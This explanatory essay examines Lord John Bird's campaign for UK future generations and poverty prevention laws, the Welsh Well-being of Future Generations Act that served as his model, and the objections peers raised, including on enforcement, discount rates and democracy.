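# John Bird's campaign for future generations and long-term policy

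## John Bird and the Welsh law he took as his model

John Bird (Lord Bird since 2015) is a British social entrepreneur and an independent member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He co-founded The Big Issue, a magazine that homeless people sell on the street. Between 2019 and 2022 he campaigned for a law that would have required public bodies across the UK to weigh the interests of people not yet born. He modelled it on the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 (the Welsh Act), which has bound public bodies in Wales since April 2016.

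Bird was born in 1946 to a poor London Irish family in a Notting Hill slum. He became homeless at five and lived in an orphanage from seven to ten. In his teens and twenties he spent several spells in prison, where he learned to read, write and print. In September 1991 he launched The Big Issue with Gordon Roddick, co-founder of the cosmetics chain The Body Shop. The House of Lords Appointments Commission, an independent body that nominates peers without party ties, put him forward for a life peerage, which he received in October 2015.

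Bird told the Lords in June 2021 that he had come "to do nothing more than prevent poverty forming in the first instance" (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), a website's reprint of the official record). A year earlier, he had said that he spent 25 years helping people in crisis and should have spent most of that time on prevention, by which he meant acting on the causes of a harm before it appears (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), also a reprint).

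Bird sits as a crossbencher, a member of the Lords who belongs to no party group, so he has no block of votes behind him. He used a private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer introduces without the government. Such a bill must pass every stage in both Houses within one session of Parliament or it fails, usually for lack of time. The Commons normally sets aside only thirteen Fridays a session for these bills. Those of MPs who won a place in a ballot come first, and a bill from the Lords joins the back of the queue. Opponents can keep talking until debating time runs out, and after that a single objection stops the bill for the day. Few get through unless ministers help. Baroness Garden of Frognal, a Liberal Democrat who backed Bird's aims, feared in 2021 that parts of his bill were too demanding for this route.

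### How the Welsh Act works

Bird told peers that he had "nicked" the bill from Wales. The Welsh law is based on the sustainable development principle, under which a public body must meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Its seven national goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and to have cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each public body must work towards all seven.

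The goals are too broad to guide the daily work of a hospital or council. Each public body must therefore set and publish its own wellbeing objectives, choose ones that contribute as much as possible to the goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. The law covered 44 bodies at first and now covers 56, including councils, health boards, fire services and the Welsh ministers. They have wide freedom in choosing their objectives. Audit Wales (2025), the public spending watchdog, found in *No time to lose* that some objectives were broad ambitions, such as giving children the best start in life, while others were principles such as "climate justice".

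In setting and pursuing its objectives a body must follow five ways of working, which the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2026), a committee of the Welsh Parliament, set out in *Fit for the Future?*:

- long term: balance today's needs against the need to safeguard later ones;
- prevention: act to stop problems occurring or getting worse;
- integration: consider how an objective affects the seven goals and the objectives of other bodies;
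- collaboration: work with any other person or body that could help;
- involvement: bring in people with an interest in the outcome, and make sure that they reflect the diversity of the area.

These five rules are about how to decide, so a council can close a library and still comply with all of them if it properly considered each one first.

The Act set up public services boards to deal with problems that cross the boundaries between services. Each board brings together the council, the health board, the fire and rescue authority and Natural Resources Wales, the environmental agency. It must also invite others, including the police and at least one voluntary body. Every five years the board assesses the state of wellbeing in its area and publishes a plan. Baroness Wilcox of Newport, who chaired the Newport board as leader of the city council, told the Lords in 2020 that its plan had turned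 theory into practical priorities, including skills, green and safe places, and sustainable travel. There are now thirteen boards, some formed by mergers. They cannot hold money or employ staff, and Denbighshire council told the Senedd committee that decisions are generally made elsewhere, by bodies that have funding.

The Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies and monitors their progress. The Auditor General for Wales, who heads Audit Wales, must examine each body at least once between elections to see whether it has applied the sustainable development principle.

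### Enforcement

A public body that sets weak objectives, or ignores good ones, risks little more than criticism. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, said in the 2021 debate that the duties may not be clear and specific enough to enforce, and that the Act has no proper mechanism for enforcing them. The vagueness is probably harder to fix, because a judge asked whether a council has done its utmost for "a more prosperous Wales" would have to decide what prosperity requires. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Senedd who had scrutinised the original bill, made a similar complaint. The Caerphilly Observer reported that he recalled that it began as a sustainability bill, that nobody could define sustainability, and that "future generations" might be "equally nebulous".

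Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, was less pessimistic. She told the Senedd committee that courts could probably review whether a body took account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance, as they have long done with comparable duties in environmental law. But these duties are procedural, so a claimant might show that a council never considered the long term but would struggle to challenge a bad decision made after considering it. Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a decision.

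Baroness Andrews, a Labour peer, said in the 2020 debate that the Act had given public bodies permission to disrupt old habits, but that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, lacked the powers to do much of what she wanted. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a formal review under section 20 of the Act. The body under review must supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it need not carry them out. Howe used the power twice. Her successor, Derek Walker, had not used it when the committee reported in March 2026, and a change in accounting rules had stopped him from building up reserves to pay for reviews. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion.

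Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible, called the Welsh law's lack of legally enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice". Defenders of this design fear that sanctions would replace cooperation with mere compliance. Academics who gave evidence also pointed to Israel, where a future generations commissioner could delay legislation and the post lasted only one term. Howe supports the Welsh model, though she would let a commissioner go to court when a body fails to comply with a section 20 review.

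The Israeli case is a fair warning about politics. The fear that penalties would create a compliance culture is less persuasive after ten years, because critics already describe one under a law without penalties. Climate Cymru spoke of "tick-box exercises", and the Institute of Welsh Affairs said that bodies use the Act's vocabulary while undermining it in practice. The committee found opinion evenly split. It recommended that the next government strengthen accountability and consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Bird's bill already provided for enforcement in the High Court, which was Lord Thomas's main reason for welcoming it.

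### The record after ten years

Supporters credit the Act with the Welsh Government's declaration of a climate emergency in 2019 and its halt to new road building two years later. In his *Future Generations Report 2025*, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025) wrote that the Act had "helped drive" ambitious transport policies, a new school curriculum and a United Nations declaration. Nobody has measured this influence, and Howe was among several witnesses who told the Senedd committee how hard it is to show that a given decision came from the Act. The climate declaration is weak evidence, since the House of Commons passed a similar motion within days without being bound by such a law. The road decision is a better example, because ministers in London made no matching move for England, but a government set on cutting emissions might have halted road building without the Act.

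The auditors' evidence is firmer, because they looked at what public bodies did. Most public bodies have written their wellbeing objectives into their main corporate strategy, and Audit Wales accepted that the Act was changing conversations and some day-to-day decisions. It also found that some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought. Only two of four new regional committees had published objectives by the legal deadline, and the Welsh Government could not produce clear evidence of how it had applied the principle to its own objectives. The Auditor General concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

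Spending is the clearest test, because prevention is one of the five ways of working and costs money. The table shows changes in spending after inflation, based on Audit Wales' figures.

| Service | Period | Real-terms change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| NHS secondary care (mainly hospitals) | 2014-15 to 2022-23 | +39% |
| NHS primary care (such as family doctors and dentists) | 2014-15 to 2022-23 | roughly stable |
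| Council children and family social services | 2014-15 to 2023-24 | +48% |
| Council library services | 2014-15 to 2023-24 | −30% |
| Council community safety | 2014-15 to 2023-24 | −36% |

Health boards do not classify primary care spending consistently, so the comparison within the NHS is rough. The figures also cannot show what would have happened without the Act, and the period includes a pandemic. Still, money moved towards treatment and crisis response, the opposite of the law's aim. Walker called the cuts to prevention "an act of collective self-sabotage".

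Audit Wales' explanation is mainly about funding, not ignorance of the law. The benefits of prevention come slowly, and often to a different body from the one that paid for it, while funding frequently arrives a year at a time. Six of the seven health boards had no approved three-year plan for 2024 to 2027 because they were in deficit. Walker asked the Welsh Government to ring-fence money for prevention. Ministers refused, arguing that earmarked budgets restrict local managers and that prevention should shape every decision, but the Senedd committee rejected that argument. A right to sue would help against a council that had never considered the future, but would help much less where a health board had considered it and lacked the money to act.

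National statistics are mixed. Direct carbon emissions fell by 27% between 2015 and 2021, according to the commissioner's report, though Wales's last coal-fired power station also stopped generating in those years. Life expectancy worsened, and Audit Wales counted 11,203 homeless people in temporary accommodation in January 2025, up from 3,577 in August 2020. Half of the 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones in the Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* showed improvement since 2015. None of these figures isolates the effect of the Act. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) has a figure that reflects the bodies' own conduct more directly. It records that only 13 of the 56 had gained accreditation for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate based on living costs.

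The Senedd committee reached much the same verdict in March 2026. It found good practice in places, but mixed progress overall and little sign of change across the whole system. Nearly 350 people took part in its public engagement, and few of them had known much about the Act. The committee called for a rapid government review, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election. It did not propose repeal. The Auditor General had asked for a review in 2020, but by the end of 2025 the Welsh Government had got no further than scoping an evaluation and looking at its costs. Wales held an election in May 2026, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) lists new wellbeing objectives among the incoming government's tasks.

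## Bird's argument against short-term government

Bird blames many of Britain's social problems on short-termism, the habit of choosing policies for their effect now or before the next election, at a later cost. He made his case in two speeches to the Lords, on 13 March 2020 (Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2020) has the text) and on 25 June 2021, which Parallel Parliament also reprints. Both speeches rely on anecdotes, and Bird never put the steps in order, but together they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

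1. Many of today's crises come from past government decisions.
2. People could have foreseen the harm when governments took those decisions.
3. Governments and Parliament spend most of their effort repairing the damage, so they do little to prevent more.
4. Ministers mean well, and their good intentions have not changed this.
5. The law should therefore make looking ahead a duty.

In 2020 Bird began by describing ten or twelve destitute people he had just seen at the station on his way into Parliament. He said that some law or government intervention had probably helped to put them there. In 2021 he described a new MP who had asked what his bill would do for a constituent in trouble. He told her "Nothing", then asked what would have happened if one of her predecessors had dealt with the cause. He joked that he could rename it the "Hindsight Bill". But hindsight is knowledge that the people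 deciding did not have, so Bird needs cases in which they could have known at the time.

### Bird's examples

Bird used the closure of Britain's large mental hospitals as an example in both speeches. He dates it to 1987, under Margaret Thatcher, though governments of both parties had been running the hospitals down since the early 1960s. Ministers promised "care in the community" instead, which Bird says barely happened. He and others warned at the time that the streets, prisons and emergency departments would fill up. He estimates that about half of the people The Big Issue worked with in 1991 were seriously mentally ill.

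Two peers who supported the aims of Bird's bill objected to his use of the asylum closures as an example. Lord Young of Norwood Green, from Labour, asked him to choose his examples more carefully, because the asylums had locked people up for years in appalling conditions and community care was a major step forward. Baroness Watkins of Tavistock, a crossbencher, said that closing them was right and that the mistake was failing to provide suitable accommodation in their place. Lord True, the minister replying, said he thought peers had misheard Bird. The confusion was understandable, because Bird had just said that mentally ill people were worse off now than in the mid-19th century. In his closing speech, Bird took a position close to Watkins's, saying that he would never defend the asylums but that it was "indefensible to close something and provide nothing to replace it".

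With this clarification, the asylum closures are probably Bird's best example. It was easy to predict that removing a service would hurt the people who depended on it, and some people did predict it. Ministers had therefore been warned, and a duty to look ahead would have helped only if it had forced them to answer the warnings or pay for a replacement. Bird's figure for 1991 is also one organisation's impression, and it does not show how many of those people would once have been in hospital.

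The Rent Act 1965 is a harder case for Bird. A Conservative law had freed landlords to let on the open market once a tenant left, so the landlord Peter Rachman drove tenants out of their homes in Notting Hill. Harold Wilson's Labour government responded with the Act, which protected tenants and let tribunals settle disputed rents. Bird called this "absolutely brilliant", but he thinks landlords then sold to middle-class buyers, poorer tenants rushed into council housing, and councils tightened their criteria until only the most desperate could get in. In his account, estates where police officers and trainee teachers had lived beside unemployed people lost that mix.

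But private renting had been shrinking for decades before 1965, and the sale of council houses from 1980 also changed the estates. An official in 1965 might have predicted that some landlords would sell, but could hardly have predicted who would live on council estates twenty years later. Bird said that a future generations law might have made governments hesitate, but Rachman's tenants needed protection at once, and hesitation would have been little use to them. A commissioner who pressed for more council building alongside the Act could have done some good.

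On tuition fees, Bird said that the coalition government formed in 2010 had thrown tomorrow away to solve an immediate problem, and that many people without family money were now frightened of going to university. Young corrected him on this too, saying that a Labour government had first introduced fees and that far more working-class children then chose to go. Young had been concerned when the coalition raised the fees to nearly £9,000, but the statistics showed that working-class students kept coming. Bird did not return to the subject in his reply. The example may even count against Bird, since a body guarding future students' interests in 2010 could easily have forecast a collapse in poorer applicants that did not happen. Graduates do carry the debt, but that was the stated purpose of the policy.

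Bird's complaint about mines, steelworks and heavy engineering resembles his final position on the asylums. The jobs, largely in the north, disappeared and were not replaced, and the damage was still there forty or fifty years later. The harm to a town that loses its main employer is easy to foresee. True, who grew up in the Nottinghamshire coalfield, recalled that his family heated their house with coal until the Clean Air Acts ended that way of life in the interests of later generations. The same people can gain from the end of coal and lose from the way it ended, so an instruction to consider the future does not settle what to do about a pit. It does support Bird's narrower demand for new work to replace the old.

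### Repair and good intentions

Bird has used the same figure, 70%, for the share of time that local authorities and the House of Lords spend repairing earlier damage. In 2020 he said local authorities had told him they spend 70% of their time on problems caused by poverty. In the same speech he suggested asking a firm such as JPMorgan to work out how much time the two Houses spend repairing the damage from earlier laws, so he evidently had no figure for Parliament then. Fifteen months later he told peers that about 70% of the Lords' time went on such repair, and he now counted lost biodiversity and closed industries as well as poverty. He cited no document for either claim, and there appears to be no published measurement to support them.

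Such a count would be hard to make. Lord Moylan, a Conservative who opposed the bill, concluded that most of the House's current business was about protecting future generations. Peers were debating the Environment Bill that week, which fits both descriptions. The Welsh spending figures are better evidence for Bird's broader claim that crises crowd out prevention, which does not depend on the 70% figure.

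Lord Bourne of Aberystwyth, a Conservative, said that two senior civil servants had told his committee that week that successive governments had always been committed to prevention and long-term planning. He asked why, if so, the country was in its present state. Lord Blunkett, a former Labour minister, named three schemes that had invested in the young, including the Sure Start programme for small children, and said that all three had been lost to austerity between 2010 and 2015. His examples suggest that governments do sometimes plan ahead but that their successors undo the work.

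Lord Browne of Ladyton, also from Labour, gave a more hopeful example. John Carnochan, who led a Strathclyde murder unit with a very high clear-up rate, decided he would rather take pride in preventing killings than in solving them. The violence reduction unit that followed treated violence as a health problem, and Browne credited it with a significant fall in violence, first in Strathclyde and then across Scotland. The example supports the case for prevention, but the unit came from a police officer's change of mind, not from a general duty to consider the future. Wales has had such a duty since 2016, and money there still moved towards treatment. Bird can fairly reply that the Welsh duty is weak, but his case then depends as much on enforcement as on foresight.

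### Objections to the reasoning

Lord Mackay of Clashfern, a former Lord Chancellor, supported the bill but could not see how anyone could plan for the unexpected. Lord Flight, a Conservative, saw this as a reason to reject it. He said that governments cannot control the biggest events and that history rarely repeats itself, so a "Hindsight Bill" could waste money on things that mattered only in the past. As an example, he said nobody had forecast Covid. The government had, however, held a pandemic flu exercise in 2016.

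Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, replied with the example of microbeads. Manufacturers put these plastic particles into cosmetics designed to wash down the plughole, and did not think about where the plastic would go. Baroness Blower, from Labour, added that we may not know what future people will want, but we can be sure they will not want toxic chemicals or foul air. These replies are good where harm follows directly from a decision, as it did with the hospitals and the pits, but much less helpful for a long chain of effects like the one Bird draws from the Rent Act. A duty to look ahead would probably do most good where somebody already knows what the consequences will be, though Bird likes to speak of "the law of unintended consequences".

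Moylan, who also called the bill anti-democratic, denied that there was a problem to solve. He argued that earlier generations had built sewers, roads and bridges and cleaned up the air and water without a future generations law. He said private investors plan ahead too, and gave the example of the Victorians who paid for the railways, who could not hope to get their money back unless the lines ran for a century or more.

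Bird replied, wrongly, that the railways "ran into the sand in 1936", when Stanley Baldwin had to rescue and nationalise them. Clement Attlee's government nationalised the railways in 1948. Even with the right date, the reply would be weak, because a company's later troubles do not prove that its founders were short-sighted. A better answer is that investors plan for customers who will pay. Nobody stood to profit from housing discharged psychiatric patients, and a firm that closes a factory does not bear the consequences of the town's decline.

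The sewers are an awkward example for both men. Parliament funded London's in 1858 only because of an emergency, when the stench of the Thames had made the Houses of Parliament almost unusable, but the engineers then built them to last.

Lord Lilley, a former Conservative cabinet minister, accepted the bill's future generations principle, which is the Welsh sustainable development principle under another name, but he did not think it belonged in law. He also used it to argue against climate policy. He said that poor countries that give up cheap fossil fuels will grow more slowly, yet even on the economist Nicholas Stern's most pessimistic assumptions, their people will be six times richer in a century. He asked why people alive now should stay poor for longer to benefit their richer descendants.

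Bird responded only with a joke about Lenin, whom Lilley had quoted. A serious reply would be that average incomes can rise sixfold while some families stay at the bottom, and Bird's main concern is poverty that passes from parents to children. Keeping a child from becoming homeless helps somebody who is poor today. Lilley's objection is a real problem for climate policy, where the costs come early and the benefits late, but it barely applies to Bird's domestic examples.

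### Discounting

Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, raised a cause of short-termism that Bird had not mentioned. When officials compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, they discount the later ones, giving them less weight the further away they are. The present value of a sum is

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the annual discount rate and *t* the number of years. Suppose that a decision taken today will cause £1 million of damage in 50 years. At 8% the damage counts as about £21,000 now, so spending £30,000 to prevent it looks like a waste. At 1% it counts as about £608,000.

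Whitty said that between the 1970s and the 2010s the official "Treasury bill discount rate" was never below 5%, was usually about 8% and sometimes reached 15%. He thought these rates had been a major obstacle to long-term thinking. By 2021 the rate was below 1%, but he did not expect that to last.

These market rates reflect what the government pays to borrow, and they include inflation. If prices rise by 7% a year, an 8% interest rate is only about 1% in real terms. The Treasury judges public projects by a different rate, set in the Green Book, its manual for weighing costs and benefits. That rate excludes inflation and does not follow the markets from day to day. According to HM Treasury, the Green Book moved in 2003 to "social time preference", an estimate of how much less society values a benefit because it comes later. Before that, the Treasury used the return that money could earn in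 the private sector, so Whitty's complaint is stronger for the earlier decades. When he spoke, the appraisal rate was 3.5%, well above the market rate he quoted.

The government has since lowered it to 3%, as the University of York (2026) announced. The economists Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, had recommended the new figure. They explained that the old 3.5% had three parts:

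- 0.5 points for pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later;
- 2 points for economic growth, because an extra pound matters less to richer people;
- 1 point for the risk of catastrophe.

Freeman and Groom assumed slower growth, of 1.5% a year, but multiplied it by 1.25 to give more weight to the difference between rich and poor. They kept the 0.5 points for time preference and subtracted 0.5 points for rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875%. They settled on 2% after comparing this with other evidence, including inflation-protected government bonds, which yielded slightly over 2%. A further point for the risk in ordinary projects brought the rate to 3%. This allowance for risk therefore accounts for most of the gap between the appraisal rate and real market rates in 2026.

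Both the old and the recommended rates fall for distant years, which makes a visible difference over half a century.

| Discount rate | Present value of £1 million due in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 8%, Whitty's usual market rate | £21,000 |
| Old Green Book: 3.5% for 30 years, then 3% | £197,000 |
| Freeman and Groom: 3% for 30 years, then 2.5% | £251,000 |
| 1% | £608,000 |

The growth term in the formula already accounts for Lilley's argument about richer descendants. Where the people who benefit will be poor, the Green Book method can give more weight to each pound they receive. With the value Freeman and Groom recommend, an extra pound for someone on half the typical income would count as about £2.40.

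Pure time preference is harder to defend to people not yet born. At a rate of 0.5% a year, it reduces the weight given to a person's wellbeing 50 years from now by about 22%, whatever that person's income. Freeman and Groom acknowledged that some approaches to welfare set this rate at zero. They kept pure time preference, but recommended publishing undiscounted figures for projects that affect later generations, so that people can debate fairness separately.

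Discounting does not explain much about Bird's examples, because the hospital and pit closures did much of their harm within a decade. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a cost of £1 million in ten years' time still counts as about £709,000. It is more likely that nobody included the harm in the calculation, or that it fell on another department's budget.

### From future generations to poverty

Since 2024 Bird has concentrated on poverty. Some of the objections don't apply to this narrower case, because most of the people who would benefit are already alive and poverty's harm to children is well documented. It also leaves out much of what his earlier bill covered, including the environment.

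Bird introduced his first Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill on 13 March 2024. UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* (2024) describes a new department that could set binding targets and that only an Act of Parliament could abolish. The bill lapsed that May, when the session ended for a general election.

Bird tried again in January 2025. UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* gave the prime minister six months to set up the ministry and required the government to sort all its spending on poverty into prevention, emergency support, help with coping and cure. This breakdown could have produced the evidence that Bird's percentages lack. In January 2026, for instance, he told peers, again without a source, that 90% of the money spent on poverty goes on the emergency. But the bill did not define the four categories, and a free school meal could belong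 in more than one. Westminster Brief's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no activity after the first reading on 29 January 2025, and this bill also lapsed at the end of its session.

Meanwhile Bird had tried to add child poverty targets to the government's Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which had a far better chance of becoming law. Ministers rejected his first amendment in June 2025. Big Issue reported that the minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, argued that targets "would not in themselves drive reductions in poverty". He returned in January 2026 with amendment 107. As printed in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, it required ministers to set binding targets for reducing the number of children in poverty and in deep poverty, first by 30 September 2026 and then at the start of each Parliament.

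Scotland already had such targets. In a press release, Big Issue (2026) said that relative child poverty had fallen by 12% there since 2018 and risen by 15% in England and Wales. Scotland also pays poorer families a special child benefit, so the comparison cannot show what the targets alone achieved. Big Issue's *'Poverty destroys us'* quotes a more modest claim by Baroness Lister, the Labour peer who co-sponsored the amendment. She recalled that campaigners had used the last Labour government's targets to press it when it lost momentum on child poverty.

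The opposing speeches are in Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026). The Earl of Effingham, for the Conservatives, feared that national targets would draw attention to statistics and away from local causes. Lord Storey, a Liberal Democrat, wanted action instead of targets, and praised the government for ending the two-child limit on benefits. Smith said that the government's strategy would lift 550,000 children out of poverty within one Parliament and that annual reports would let the public judge it. In his closing speech, transcribed on the website Westminster Brief, Bird conceded that targets could only be part of the answer, and asked about the other 4 million children.

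He did not force a vote. UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records the day's first division on the next amendment, 108. Smith's annual reports meet part of Bird's demand, since they will show whether child poverty is falling. But targets in law were meant to bind a later government to keep trying to reduce it, and the reports do not do that.

Ten months later, in *Labour has got behind poverty prevention so should support my bill*, Bird (2026) welcomed the government's new promise to prevent poverty and asked ministers to back another private member's bill. He wrote on 23 November that he would introduce it that week. The bill would put a commissioner in charge of preventing poverty, a job he says about eight departments now share. A commissioner is a smaller demand than a ministry and closer to the Welsh model. The bill had no recorded outcome by early December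 2026.

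## The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill and the objections to it

Before he turned his attention to poverty, Bird spent almost three years trying to create a legal duty to consider the future. His fullest attempt was the 2021 bill, which had 44 clauses. It built on the future generations principle, which Bird had taken from the Welsh Act. Lord McConnell of Glenscorrodale, a former First Minister of Scotland, traced the principle's wording to a 1987 report by a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland.

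The sustainable development principle requires protecting later people's ability to meet their needs, which is a lower standard than leaving them as well off as people are today. It gives no rule for cases where the needs of different generations conflict. English planning policy already contains the principle. The barrister Gethin Thomas (2020), in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, quoted a 2019 judgment about a third runway at Heathrow, in which the High Court called sustainable development "an uncontroversial concept". Neither the government, which wanted the runway, nor the runway's opponents had to reject the principle. Any effect of Bird's bill would therefore have come from its mechanisms for putting the principle into practice.

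### What the bill required

The Welsh Act lists its goals, but Bird's bill left its goals to be set after a public consultation, called the "national conversation". The consultation had to finish within nine months and pay particular attention to children and young people. A minister would then have set the goals in regulations that both Houses had to approve. The minister had to show Parliament the consultation's recommendations, but the bill did not require the minister to adopt them.

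Each public body would have had to publish objectives "designed to maximise its contribution" to every goal, and then meet them. The bill left out Parliament and devolved functions. It did cover private companies while they carried out public functions, such as running government properties, as Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, pointed out. Public bodies and ministers would also have had to produce:

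- an impact assessment for any change in spending, tax or policy, looking at least 25 years ahead, or a statement of why the change did not need one;
- a yearly account of spending, split into prevention, work to stop an existing problem getting worse, and "acute" spending that only manages it, with an explanation if the share for prevention had not grown;
- a futures and forecasting report within a year of each general election, covering trends and risks for at least 25 years and each department's plans for them;
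- national indicators and milestones, with annual reports on progress.

The bill defined its spending categories, unlike Bird's later poverty bill. But each body would have classified its own spending by purpose, so a hospital could have argued that a hip replacement prevents later falls.

Under the bill, the head of the National Audit Office could have examined how far public bodies applied the principle. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's official economic forecaster, would have judged progress towards the milestones and advised the Treasury on long-term risks, including total economic collapse. A joint committee of six peers and six MPs would have examined bills for their long-term effects. An existing minister in each department would have promoted the principle. A Future Generations Commission would have advised and reviewed public bodies, helped by a citizens'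 panel of at least 50 people that replaced a third of its members every six months.

Bird's notes put the cost of the commission at about £2 million a year and the cost of the joint committee at £486,000. The Welsh commissioner's office received £1.48 million in 2018-19, so the new commission would have had only about a third more money to watch over Whitehall and every council in England. The notes gave no figure for the cost to public bodies, which would probably have been by far the largest cost.

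### One decision under the bill

If an education secretary had wanted to end a national grant for children's centres in England, the decision under the 2021 bill would have gone roughly as follows.

1. The department already has a published objective, say that 75% of five-year-olds will be ready for school by the next election.
2. Because the cut changes public spending, the department publishes an impact assessment. The minister who promotes the principle there can argue against the cut.
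3. If the assessment predicts harm to the objective, the department must say how it will reduce the harm. It may still go ahead.
4. If the cut needs a new law, the joint committee can propose amendments.
5. The department's next spending account shows a smaller share for prevention, and the department has to explain why. The OBR may report that the country is likely to miss a milestone.
6. The commission reviews the department and recommends restoring part of the grant. The department must take all reasonable steps to comply, unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another course, and it must publish its answer.
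7. After six months the commission can investigate whether the department dealt with the recommendation properly, and then ask the High Court for an order. A parent could also sue directly, within a year of the decision.

The bill would not have forbidden the cut. The department could even have lowered its target from 75% to 65%, because the bill let it revise its objectives at any time. It would have had to defend the new target in public, which would have made the cut slower and more embarrassing. That might have saved some programmes, but Sure Start declined after 2010 even though the decline was public knowledge. The department's objectives would also have expired at the next scheduled general election, which is strange for a bill against electoral short-termism.

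### The versions and the Welsh enforcement problem

The first version of the bill, in 2019, listed its own goals. By March 2020 Bird had replaced the list with a consultation, which Gethin Thomas noted would include a citizens' assembly. The 2020 bill proposed a single commissioner, as in Wales. According to a summary by the APPG on Limits to Growth, a cross-party group in Parliament, it also required medium-sized and larger companies to consider how their activities affected the country's wellbeing. It applied the same principle to public contracts.

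Baroness Brady, a Conservative, doubted that the duty on companies would work. She told the Lords in March 2020 that firms were already skilled at writing reports on social responsibility, and that pressure from investors did more to change their behaviour. Lord Aberdare, a crossbencher and a trustee of the National Library of Wales, had seen the Welsh Act produce modest but useful changes in the library's planning. He asked Bird how many organisations the bill would cover, and urged him to start with fewer and simplify the structure (Parallel Parliament reprints both speeches).

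The 2021 bill dropped companies and contracts from its stated purposes and replaced the commissioner with a commission. But it also added the new role for the OBR and the ministers in each department, so it was hardly the simplification Aberdare had wanted. According to Bird's notes, the commission would include an expert from each country of the UK and young people from the devolved nations. The bill itself defines it only as "a group of individuals".

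The change from one commissioner to several does little for enforcement. The provisions that answer the Welsh problem were already in the 2020 bill:

- A body had to meet its objectives, whereas the Welsh law requires only reasonable steps towards them.
- Anyone could bring a claim in the High Court, or its equivalent in Scotland or Northern Ireland, and had a year to do so. Ordinary judicial review normally allows three months.
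- The commissioner, or later the commission, could go to court as well.
- The court could make any order it thought just, and could impose a fine.

Wales still lacks these powers, and in *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations* (2026) the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales asked the incoming Welsh Parliament to strengthen its Act. But Bird's drafting had weaknesses. A body that must meet its own objectives has good reason to choose easy ones. The word "maximise" should prevent that, but a body cannot maximise progress towards several goals at once if the goals compete for the same money. The commission would have received the fines and also written the guidance that courts considered before imposing them. The right to sue covered the duties on objectives and recommendations but not the duty to publish an impact assessment, so a claimant who complained of a missing assessment would probably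 have needed ordinary judicial review.

### Does the bill distrust voters?

Lord Moylan called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic" in the June 2021 debate (full text on Parallel Parliament). He based this on Bird's own notes, which he described as an essay on why democracy cannot be trusted.

The notes rely mainly on Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard. Laws made today will bind people who had no say in them, and democracies respond to those who can vote. Thompson considered several reasons for thinking future people need no special protection. One is that parents care about their descendants, but this concern weakens with each generation, and many voters have no children. Another is that later generations inherit knowledge and capital, but these may not make up for irreversible environmental damage. Baroness Blower's point about toxic chemicals and foul air also came from Thompson.

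Bird was careless with some of his evidence for this. He cited a paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin to show that democracy is biased towards the present, but the paper is about impatience in individuals. He also wrote that humans had wiped out 60% of all animal populations between 1970 and 2014. The conservation charity WWF had actually reported an average fall of 60% in the size of the vertebrate populations it tracks.

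Thompson argues well, without relying on these claims, that elections leave future people out. It is less clear that a commission would represent them, because people who do not yet exist cannot choose, correct or dismiss its members. Lord Howarth of Newport, a Labour peer sympathetic to the bill, asked in 2020 who would hold such a powerful commissioner to account. He also observed that well-meaning people with good evidence still disagree about which policies are enlightened.

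Lord Shipley, a Liberal Democrat, replied to Moylan that the bill was not anti-democratic, because it would help people understand how today's decisions affect later generations. This is a fair defence of the forecasts and impact assessments, which give voters more information and leave the decision to politicians, but it does not address the role of the courts. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd welcomed the bill because politicians "could not give way to short-term or electoral interests". Electoral interests are how voters control politicians, so Thomas was praising the same feature that Moylan objected to.

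Bird joked that he had learned from his "good friend" Moylan that he was anti-democratic. More seriously, he said that no government could be left to look after the future by itself, and that he would go around the country "stirring the people up". That plan suggests he does not distrust voters, but it does not justify letting a judge order an elected council to follow the commission's advice. Moylan's objection is reasonable against that power but weak against most of the rest of the bill.

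Lord Lilley's constitutional objection is easier to answer. He disliked bills that try to bind future Parliaments to fashionable ideas, and added that they are futile because no Parliament can bind another. If so, the bill could not have done the harm he feared. A later government could have repealed it, as the Conservatives repealed Labour's legal targets for child poverty in 2016. The law could still have made such a government either comply or repeal it openly. The national goals were also due for review every five years.

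### The government's objections

Lord True, replying for the government, said that ministers shared Bird's aims but not his methods. He argued that the Treasury's Green Book already makes officials consider the wider social effects of spending, and that the government creates new public bodies only when they are clearly needed. This only partly answers Bird, because the Green Book gives outsiders no right to demand that a department meet a long-term objective.

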